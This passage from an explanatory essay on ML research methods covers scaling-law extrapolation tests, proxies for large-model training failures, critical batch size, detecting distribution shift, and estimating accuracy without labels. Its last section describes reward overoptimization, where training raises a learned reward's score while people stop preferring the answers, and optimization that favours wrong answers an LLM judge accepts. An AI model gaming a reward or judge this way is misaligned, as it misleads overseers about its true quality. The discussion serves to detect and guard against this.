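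In these cases, hardware stays fixed in every test, so neither tuning nor larger runs on the same chips can reveal its effect. This also complicates Sutton's account, because compute didn't become equally cheap for every method. Some successes credited to the generality of a method may instead be due to its reliance on matrix multiplications, which the available hardware runs efficiently. Hooker concedes that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on other hardware, so the hardware lottery is easier to illustrate than to test.

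An LSTM reads tokens in sequence, which leaves much of a GPU idle and puts it at a disadvantage in practice. Gundlach and colleagues measured operations instead of time, so the widening gap they found between LSTMs and transformers doesn't reflect this disadvantage. Hardware alone therefore doesn't explain why the transformer won.

### The pace of the whole field

None of this has stopped AI progress overall. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one capability index. The best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, compared with a trend of 6 points a year among non-reasoning models up to February 2025.

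The index also shows non-reasoning models falling behind while the field kept advancing. GPT-4.5, the last leading non-reasoning model in the data, scored 137.6 in February 2025, below the 142.7 that the reasoning model o1 had scored two months earlier. Developers could switch to reasoning models instead of fixing whatever was slowing the older approach.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures. The fourth measure used unusual machine-learning tasks that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, though it had little data from before reasoning models. The other three focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Progress may have been slower on tasks that are harder to check.

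More recent evidence supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) reports that METR, in an investigation at Anthropic, found capabilities advancing about twice as fast (interval about 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* objects that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with clear answers and greatly overstate what AI systems can do in real research.

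OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports both views. Between March and October, the estimated share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%. The agents improved rapidly but still failed more than half the time. Their success rate varied by task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models.

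A rising index can't show that wrong rules cost nothing, because it has no record of how fast the field would have moved without them. Growing budgets also hide the cost. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1 times a year. At that rate, one can calculate how long compute would have to grow to make up for missing a given improvement:

| Missed improvement | Efficiency gain | Growth in compute that makes up for it |
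|---|---|---|
| Muon instead of AdamW, low estimate | 1.1 | under 1 month |
| Muon instead of AdamW, high estimate | 1.4 | 3 months |
| Hoffmann and colleagues' division of compute, refitted constants | 2.3 | 7 months |
| The same, original constants | 3.7 | 11 months |
| Transformer instead of LSTM, extrapolated to 2023 | 352 | 4 years |

By this rough measure, most of the mistakes whose effects are known delayed language models by months, which is too little to notice in an index that spans several years. Missing an improvement as large as the transformer would delay them by years, but an index built from existing models would still rise steadily, since every model in it would lack that improvement.

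## Detecting that a rule has stopped holding

An index of finished models can't show which rules were wrong, so researchers have to test the rules. This is easier for a team that can train models at intermediate sizes than for a hospital using an X-ray model, because the hospital may not learn its new patients' correct diagnoses for months.

### Predicting a size kept out of the fit

The basic test of a training rule is to train models of several sizes, tune each one, fit a scaling law to the smaller ones, and predict the loss of a larger one left out of the fit. Lourie and colleagues kept their 268-million-parameter models for a final test. In *On the Difficulty of Extrapolation with NN Scaling*, Metz suggests treating the fitted curve as the best achievable loss. If a large run ends above the curve, the team should suspect a bad setting before concluding that scale has stopped helping.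 But the test doesn't show which setting is bad, and Metz needed 432 runs to trace one miss to the learning rate.

A large model can also miss its predicted loss because of a fault in the small runs. Suppose a team trains models of 4, 8, 16 and 32 million parameters and fits a straight line to the logarithm of reducible loss against the logarithm of size. The predicted log loss at 1 billion parameters is a weighted sum of the four measured log losses, with weights of −1.7, −0.4, 0.9 and 2.2. If poor tuning makes the smallest model's reducible loss 5% too high, the line becomes too steep and the predicted loss comes out 8% too low. The team would then see a higher loss than predicted and blame the large model, even though it had trained well.

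Random error grows with distance for the same reason. If each measurement has an error of σ, the standard error of the prediction at x is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x-\bar{x})^2}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}}$$

where the x_i are the logarithms of the n sizes and x̄ is their average. For the four sizes above, this gives 1.2σ at 64 million parameters, 2.9σ at 1 billion and 5.9σ at 100 billion.

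This calculation assumes the team knows the floor E, which it usually has to estimate. The table compares two invented curves with different floors, 2.0 + 2.0x^(−0.2) and 1.5 + 2.5x^(−0.153), where x is the model's number of parameters divided by 4 million.

| Parameters | Loss with a floor of 2.0 | Loss with a floor of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 8 million | 3.74 | 3.75 |
| 16 million | 3.52 | 3.52 |
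| 32 million | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| 256 million | 2.87 | 2.82 |
| 1 billion | 2.66 | 2.57 |
| 100 billion | 2.26 | 2.03 |

Measurements with an error of 0.01 can't distinguish the curves at sizes up to 32 million parameters, but a run at 256 million can, so the held-out size should be much larger than the fitted ones. Lourie and colleagues also expect a few widely spaced sizes to be more informative than many close together. In their own predictions, tuning the settings separately for each combination of model size and amount of text halved the squared error on the final test, and lowering the learning rate during each run cut it by 98%.

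Passing the test supports a rule only up to the held-out size. Metz's line held while width grew more than a hundredfold, then failed. The test also misses a setting that is equally bad at every size, because the losses still lie on a smooth curve. It can also miss errors that cancel out, as they did in the loss curve of Kaplan and colleagues.

### Four diagnostics for small experiments

Lourie and colleagues turn the assumptions behind small experiments into four checks, which they illustrate with their comparison of pre-norm and post-norm:

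1. Check that the search came close to the best settings. Near the optimum, the loss should rise roughly as the square of the distance from the best settings, plus some noise. If the losses from a random search don't show this pattern, the search has probably missed the optimum. Pre-norm showed it readily, but post-norm showed it only among its very best runs.
2. Check that tuning gets easier with size. Good settings should fill a growing share of the search space, or the settings may not carry over to a large model. For pre-norm, the losses gathered into a clear peak near the best value. Post-norm improved only slightly, and many of its runs stayed at a second, worse peak.
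3. Check that loss still tracks ability. This requires tasks on which small models already do better than chance, such as the easy part of ARC, a set of science questions. Both architectures followed the same curve of accuracy against loss.
4. Check that the scaling law predicts the held-out size. The law worked very well for pre-norm and reasonably for post-norm, which probably needed more tuning. Fits with a shared floor and with separate floors predicted the held-out size about equally well, so this check couldn't decide between them.

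The pattern in the first check also indicates how many runs a search needs. If γ hyperparameters matter near the optimum and noise is small, the share of random settings within t of the best loss is proportional to t^(γ/2). The gap between the best of M random settings and the best loss is therefore proportional to M^(−2/γ). Ten times as many runs shrink this gap a hundredfold when γ is 1, but only about threefold when γ is 4. Lourie and colleagues found that γ fell to about one as models grew.

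They use this formula to work out how to divide a budget between sizes. The smallest size should get many runs because they take little compute and because errors at the ends of the range have the most influence on the prediction, as the weights −1.7 and 2.2 showed. They have not yet tried this plan. The diagnostics also apply only to changes in the model, because changing the training data breaks the link between loss and ability that the third check relies on.

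### Provoking large-model failures in small models

At ordinary settings, some training failures appear only in models too large for most researchers to study. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues reproduced two of these failures in small models by raising the learning rate (*Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, 2023).

In one failure, the attention logits (the scores that determine how much each token draws on the others) become so large that each token attends to only one other. Researchers had already seen this in a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters and fixed it with QK-Norm. In the second failure, the scores for the possible next tokens drift towards large negative values. Wortsman and colleagues saw this in a model with only 2.4 million parameters at a learning rate of 0.1. In both cases, the fix others had developed for large models also worked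 on small ones.

They summarize how much a model depends on its learning rate by

$$\text{sensitivity} = \text{average over } \eta \text{ of } \left[\min(\ell(\eta),\, \ell_0) - \ell^{*}\right]$$

where ℓ(η) is the final loss at learning rate η, ℓ₀ is the loss before training and ℓ* is the lowest final loss. They used seven rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. Suppose a model starts at a loss of 10.4 and finishes at 3.3, 3.1, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.4 for the five lowest rates. If training diverges at the two highest, its sensitivity is 2.24. If those two runs instead finish at 3.5 and 3.8, its sensitivity is 0.31. The best loss is 3.0 in both cases, so a researcher who compared only best losses would miss the difference.

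Without QK-Norm, training broke down at lower learning rates as models grew, so a small model trained at a high rate can reveal a problem that a larger one would have at a lower rate. With QK-Norm, even a model of 1.2 billion parameters trained successfully at a learning rate of 0.3. Sensitivity to the learning rate also fell with longer warmup and with weight decay set independently of the learning rate. muP kept the best learning rate constant across model sizes but did not reduce sensitivity.

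Sensitivity still rose with model size, and it rose faster when the models gained layers than when they gained width. Lourie and colleagues found larger models easier to tune, but they measured something different. They counted settings close to the best and increased the amount of text with model size, whereas Wortsman and colleagues averaged over a fixed range that included very high learning rates and trained every model for the same number of steps. Both findings can hold because a large model can have many good settings and still fail badly outside them.

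Wortsman and colleagues also tried to predict a failure. In their experiments, every run whose largest attention logit was above 10,000 after 2,000 steps eventually diverged. By fitting curves to the smaller models, they predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would cross that limit at a learning rate of 0.01 without QK-Norm. When they trained the model, it diverged, and its largest logit was close to the predicted value. To check the limit separately, they forced large logits on a model with 10 million parameters. Its loss began to worsen at around 1,000, and by 10,000 the model was worse than one with no attention or other hidden layers.

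The same approach revealed an unexpected problem. AdamW adds a small constant, 10⁻⁸ by default, to the number by which it divides each gradient. Gradients shrank as the model and the learning rate grew, and in the largest model at the highest rate, their typical size was close to this constant. The update is then about half its intended size, and it would fall to 9% if the gradients became ten times smaller still. Lowering the constant to 10⁻¹⁵ reduced the loss of a 4.8-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.3.

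To make these forecasts, researchers need to track the right quantity and know roughly at what value it becomes dangerous. Wortsman and colleagues studied slow divergence, so their results may not extend to sudden spikes in the loss. A stable setting can also be inefficient. For example, Xiao's wide models trained smoothly with QK-Norm at a learning rate that was still too high.

### Measuring the critical batch size directly

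A team can also test a batch-size rule on the run it plans to change. Estimating the critical batch size from the gradient noise scale takes little compute, but it assumes plain gradient descent, and the commonly used version also assumes that the loss curves equally in every direction. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (Merrill, Arora and colleagues, 2025) instead measures the critical batch size directly.

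One way to measure the critical batch size is to take a saved copy of a partly trained model and continue training it several times with different batch sizes. When the batch is k times larger, the learning rate is multiplied by √k, the usual rule for Adam. Each run trains on 2 billion tokens. The critical batch size is the largest one whose loss is within 0.01 of the loss at every smaller size.

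For OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, the critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly during training and levelled off at about 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. The curves for the two models were similar, so measurements on a small model may be enough to plan a larger run. The noise scale was several orders of magnitude lower than the critical batch size, and for the larger model it didn't follow the same trend. McCandlish and colleagues had reported much better agreement, within about one order of magnitude across their tasks.

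Merrill and colleagues then trained the 1-billion-parameter model on 658 billion tokens, doubling the batch size twice during training. They compared it with two runs at fixed batch sizes:

| Batch size in documents | Training steps saved | Final training loss | Loss on answers to test questions (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 throughout | none | 2.549 | 1.000 |
| 1,024, then 2,048, then 4,096 | 43% | 2.543 | 1.008 |
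| 4,096 throughout | 75% | 2.551 | 1.019 |

Raising the batch size during training saved many steps without increasing the training loss, but the small batch gave slightly better results on the test questions. The differences in training loss are smaller than the tolerance of 0.01, which Merrill and colleagues chose arbitrarily. If loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.05, a difference of 0.01 corresponds to about 8% of the compute, so a drop in efficiency that large can go undetected with this method.

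The method can also make a batch size look too large when it isn't. At 17 million tokens per batch, a branch has only about 120 steps to recover from the change, which may be too few. The square-root rule may also give the branch the wrong learning rate. A more careful measurement would try several rates in each branch.

### Detecting a change in the inputs

The first thing to check with a finished model is whether the new inputs differ from the old. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways of doing this with a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of data could plausibly come from the same distribution.

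Such tests work poorly on raw images, which consist of thousands of numbers, so most of the methods first reduce each image to a few numbers. The best method used the probabilities that the classifier gives to each class. For each class, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the shares of old and new images with a probability below each value, and finds the largest gap. Testing ten classes gives ten chances of a false alarm, so Rabanser and colleagues tested each gap at the 0.5% significance level instead of 5%. To be significant, a gap has to reach about 8 percentage points with 1,000 old and 1,000 new images, and about 24 with 100 of each.

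Another method is to train a domain classifier to distinguish old images from new ones and test it on images it has not seen. If it beats random guessing, the distributions differ. On 1,000 test images split equally between old and new, 54% accuracy is enough to rule out chance at the usual 5% significance level, but with only 50 images it takes about 64%.

Rabanser and colleagues applied these tests to sets of handwritten digits and small photographs that they had altered, for instance by adding noise, rotating images or removing examples of one class. The table gives the share of shifts each method detected.

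| New images | Classifier's probabilities | Raw pixels | Domain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 3% | 1% |
| 100 | 47% | 36% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 54% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 72% | 67% |

The averages combine very different detection rates for large and small shifts. With 100 images, the best method detected 82% of large shifts but only 14% of small ones. Even with 10,000 images, it detected only 54% of the small ones.

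A detectable shift in the data may not harm a model's accuracy. In one experiment, Rabanser and colleagues trained a model on photographs of objects from one range of angles and evaluated it on another. Their statistical test for shift detected the change, but the model was just as accurate on the new angles. They also found a significant difference between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, because the sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right. A team that retrained its model after every detected shift would waste much of its effort.

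The opposite error, missing a harmful shift, is more dangerous, and Plaut's CoinRun results suggest that some established detection methods are prone to it.

To find out whether a shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the images that the domain classifier most confidently identifies as new and checking the model on those. This requires someone who can supply correct labels, but only 0.1% to 1% of the images needed them.

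### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods try to estimate a model's accuracy on new data without new labels. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose average thresholded confidence, which uses the probability that a model gives its chosen answer. Suppose the model is wrong on 10% of labelled cases from the original source. The researcher sets the threshold at the confidence level below which 10% of those cases fall, perhaps 0.62. If 24% of the new cases fall below 0.62, the predicted accuracy is 76%. The method assumes only that the share of cases below the threshold stays equal to the error rate, so the cases below it don't have to be the ones the model gets wrong.

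Garg and colleagues compared this with a simpler method, which uses the model's average confidence as its estimated accuracy. They first calibrated the models by temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's scores by one fitted number so that its confidence better matches its accuracy on the original source. The table shows each estimate's average error in percentage points.

| Shift | Thresholded confidence | Average confidence |
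|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 0.8 | 6.0 |
| Amazon reviews | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Satellite images | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Animals, familiar kinds | 4.2 | 10.5 |
| Animals, new kinds within the same classes | 11.4 | 26.1 |
| Objects, new kinds within the same classes | 18.3 | 29.9 |

Thresholded confidence had the smaller error in every row. However, it is least reliable when the new data contain kinds of things that were not in the model's training data, which is also when a warning would be most useful.

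Garg and colleagues' method, which predicts accuracy from the share of cases above a confidence threshold, can still work when some shortcuts fail. If a model uses both a shortcut and a causal feature, its confidence tends to be low when the two disagree. As the shortcut becomes less reliable, they disagree more often, so more cases fall below the threshold and the predicted accuracy falls. Garg and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct in a simple version of this situation, but their proof doesn't cover a model that relies on the shortcut alone. If the shortcut takes only two values, such a model can be equally confident in every case, and its confidence would stay the same as its accuracy fell from 95% to 50%.

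No method can estimate a model's accuracy on new data correctly in every case without labels for that data. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on yes-or-no labels, and then every label flips while the new inputs look exactly like the old ones. The model's accuracy falls to 10%, but the method receives the same information as before, so it must give the same estimate.

Less extreme changes cause the same difficulty. In the flu example, 5% of patients have flu, and 13.5% have both fever and a cough. Suppose a simple model diagnoses flu in everyone with both symptoms, and the share with both then rises to 38%. If the cause is an epidemic in which 40% of patients have flu, the model's accuracy is 86%. If flu is instead as common as before among patients with the same symptoms, its accuracy is 73%. The symptoms alone can't distinguish the first case, label shift, from the second, covariate shift.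 Garg and colleagues prove more generally that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy can be determined only under assumptions that also determine how labels depend on the new inputs.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes importance weighting, which gives old labelled cases more weight if similar cases are common in the new data. This method assumes that P(Y | X) hasn't changed, so in the flu example it would still give 73% during an epidemic. The paper notes that most research has assumed a single source of change, but in practice the population and the quality of the data can change together.

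### Agreement between models

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use agreement between models instead of one model's confidence. Agreement is the share of cases on which two models give the same answer, so measuring it takes no labels. They found that when models' accuracy on shifted data is a linear function of their accuracy on the original data, agreement between pairs of neural networks follows nearly the same line.

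In experiments on photographs with artificial fog, the agreement line had a slope of 0.870 and an intercept of −0.239. For a model with 90% accuracy on ordinary photographs, Φ⁻¹ of the accuracy is 1.282. The line maps this to 0.876, which corresponds to a predicted accuracy of 81% on the foggy photographs. The line through the true accuracies gives 80%.

Where the pattern held, the average error was at most 2 percentage points. Researchers can also tell when the estimate is unlikely to be reliable, because agreement is too scattered to fit a line well. On Camelyon17, where accuracy at a new hospital was hard to predict, a line explained only 26% of the variation in accuracy and 23% in agreement. For older methods such as random forests, the agreement line didn't match the accuracy line.

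The warning from model agreement fails if the labels change but the inputs do not, since agreement then stays the same. It may also fail if all the models learned the same shortcut, because they could keep agreeing while making the same mistakes. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) extends the approach to foundation models, large models that developers adapt to many tasks.

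*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) uses an outside foundation model to help estimate the tested model's performance. It argues that estimates based only on the tested model weaken under shift because the shift amplifies that model's biases. The method combines the two models' predictions into a reference and measures how often the tested model agrees with that reference. The paper reports consistent improvements over earlier methods, but the method can't detect a mistake that both models make.

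### Tests on language models

Recent tests on language models show the same weakness. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) estimated performance on two altered versions of MATH, a collection of mathematics problems. One changed surface details such as the numbers, and the other changed the reasoning required. A standard method that adjusts for observed differences overestimated performance on both, and by more when the reasoning had changed. The paper's alternative gives a worst-case estimate instead of a single figure, but the researcher has to assume how strongly unobserved differences affect the result.

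A model's confidence can also become useless as a signal. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a larger model's internal values as input, to predict whether a video-language model had seen enough of a video to answer a question. On an outside benchmark, the probe's accuracy was 14% with the original threshold and 87% with a threshold chosen using the new data. Temperature scaling couldn't fix this, because it doesn't change which cases fall on each side of the fixed threshold. A correction for label shift couldn't either, because it starts from the share of cases above the threshold that had failed.

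The repair required labels and helped only when the share of positive cases had changed. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) adds that earlier studies of calibration under shift examined changes in the inputs, but not in the distribution of labels that people give them.

Correctly labelling a small random sample of new cases avoids these assumptions. If a model's accuracy has fallen from 90% to 76%, a sample of 200 will estimate the new figure to within about 6 points, enough to detect the fall. Label-free methods are more useful for deciding when to collect such a sample than for replacing it.

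### Checking a proxy against an independent measure

A learned reward should be checked repeatedly because training keeps changing the outputs it scores. At regular intervals, developers can save a copy of the model, collect its answers to a fixed set of prompts, and have people judge them without seeing the reward's score. If the score keeps rising but people no longer prefer the newer answers, developers should stop training or return to an earlier copy. One good result early in training doesn't rule out later failure, because the overoptimization curves rise before they fall.

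Small declines are hard to detect this way. If people compare 400 pairs of answers from two saved copies of a model, the measured preference has a margin of error of about 5 points. Developers often use another language model as a judge to get more comparisons, but the judge is a proxy too, so it needs checking against human labels.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) studies how to correct for a judge's errors. Suppose people label a calibration set and find that the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the true accuracy on new answers is θ, the judge should accept a share of

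$$0.9\,\theta + 0.3\,(1-\theta)$$

If the judge accepts 60%, θ is 50%. This correction still works when the share of correct answers differs between the calibration set and the new set, as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same.

A different correction uses how often accepted and rejected answers turn out to be correct, and it can fail badly. If 75% of the calibration answers were correct, 90% of the accepted answers and 30% of the rejected ones were correct. Applied to the new answers, those figures give an estimated accuracy of 66%, when the true accuracy is 50%. In the paper's simulations, the correction based on the judge's error rates also remained unbiased under this kind of shift. Most existing methods rely on an assumption that the shift violates.

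Optimization can break the better correction too, because it favours wrong answers that the judge accepts. If true accuracy stays at 50% but the judge comes to accept 60% of wrong answers instead of 30%, it will accept 75% of all answers. The old error rates then give an estimated accuracy of 75%, a false gain of 25 points. People therefore have to label fresh answers from the current model at each check. Developers also have to keep those labels out of training and rarely use them to choose between copies of the model, or the independent measure will become another target for optimization.
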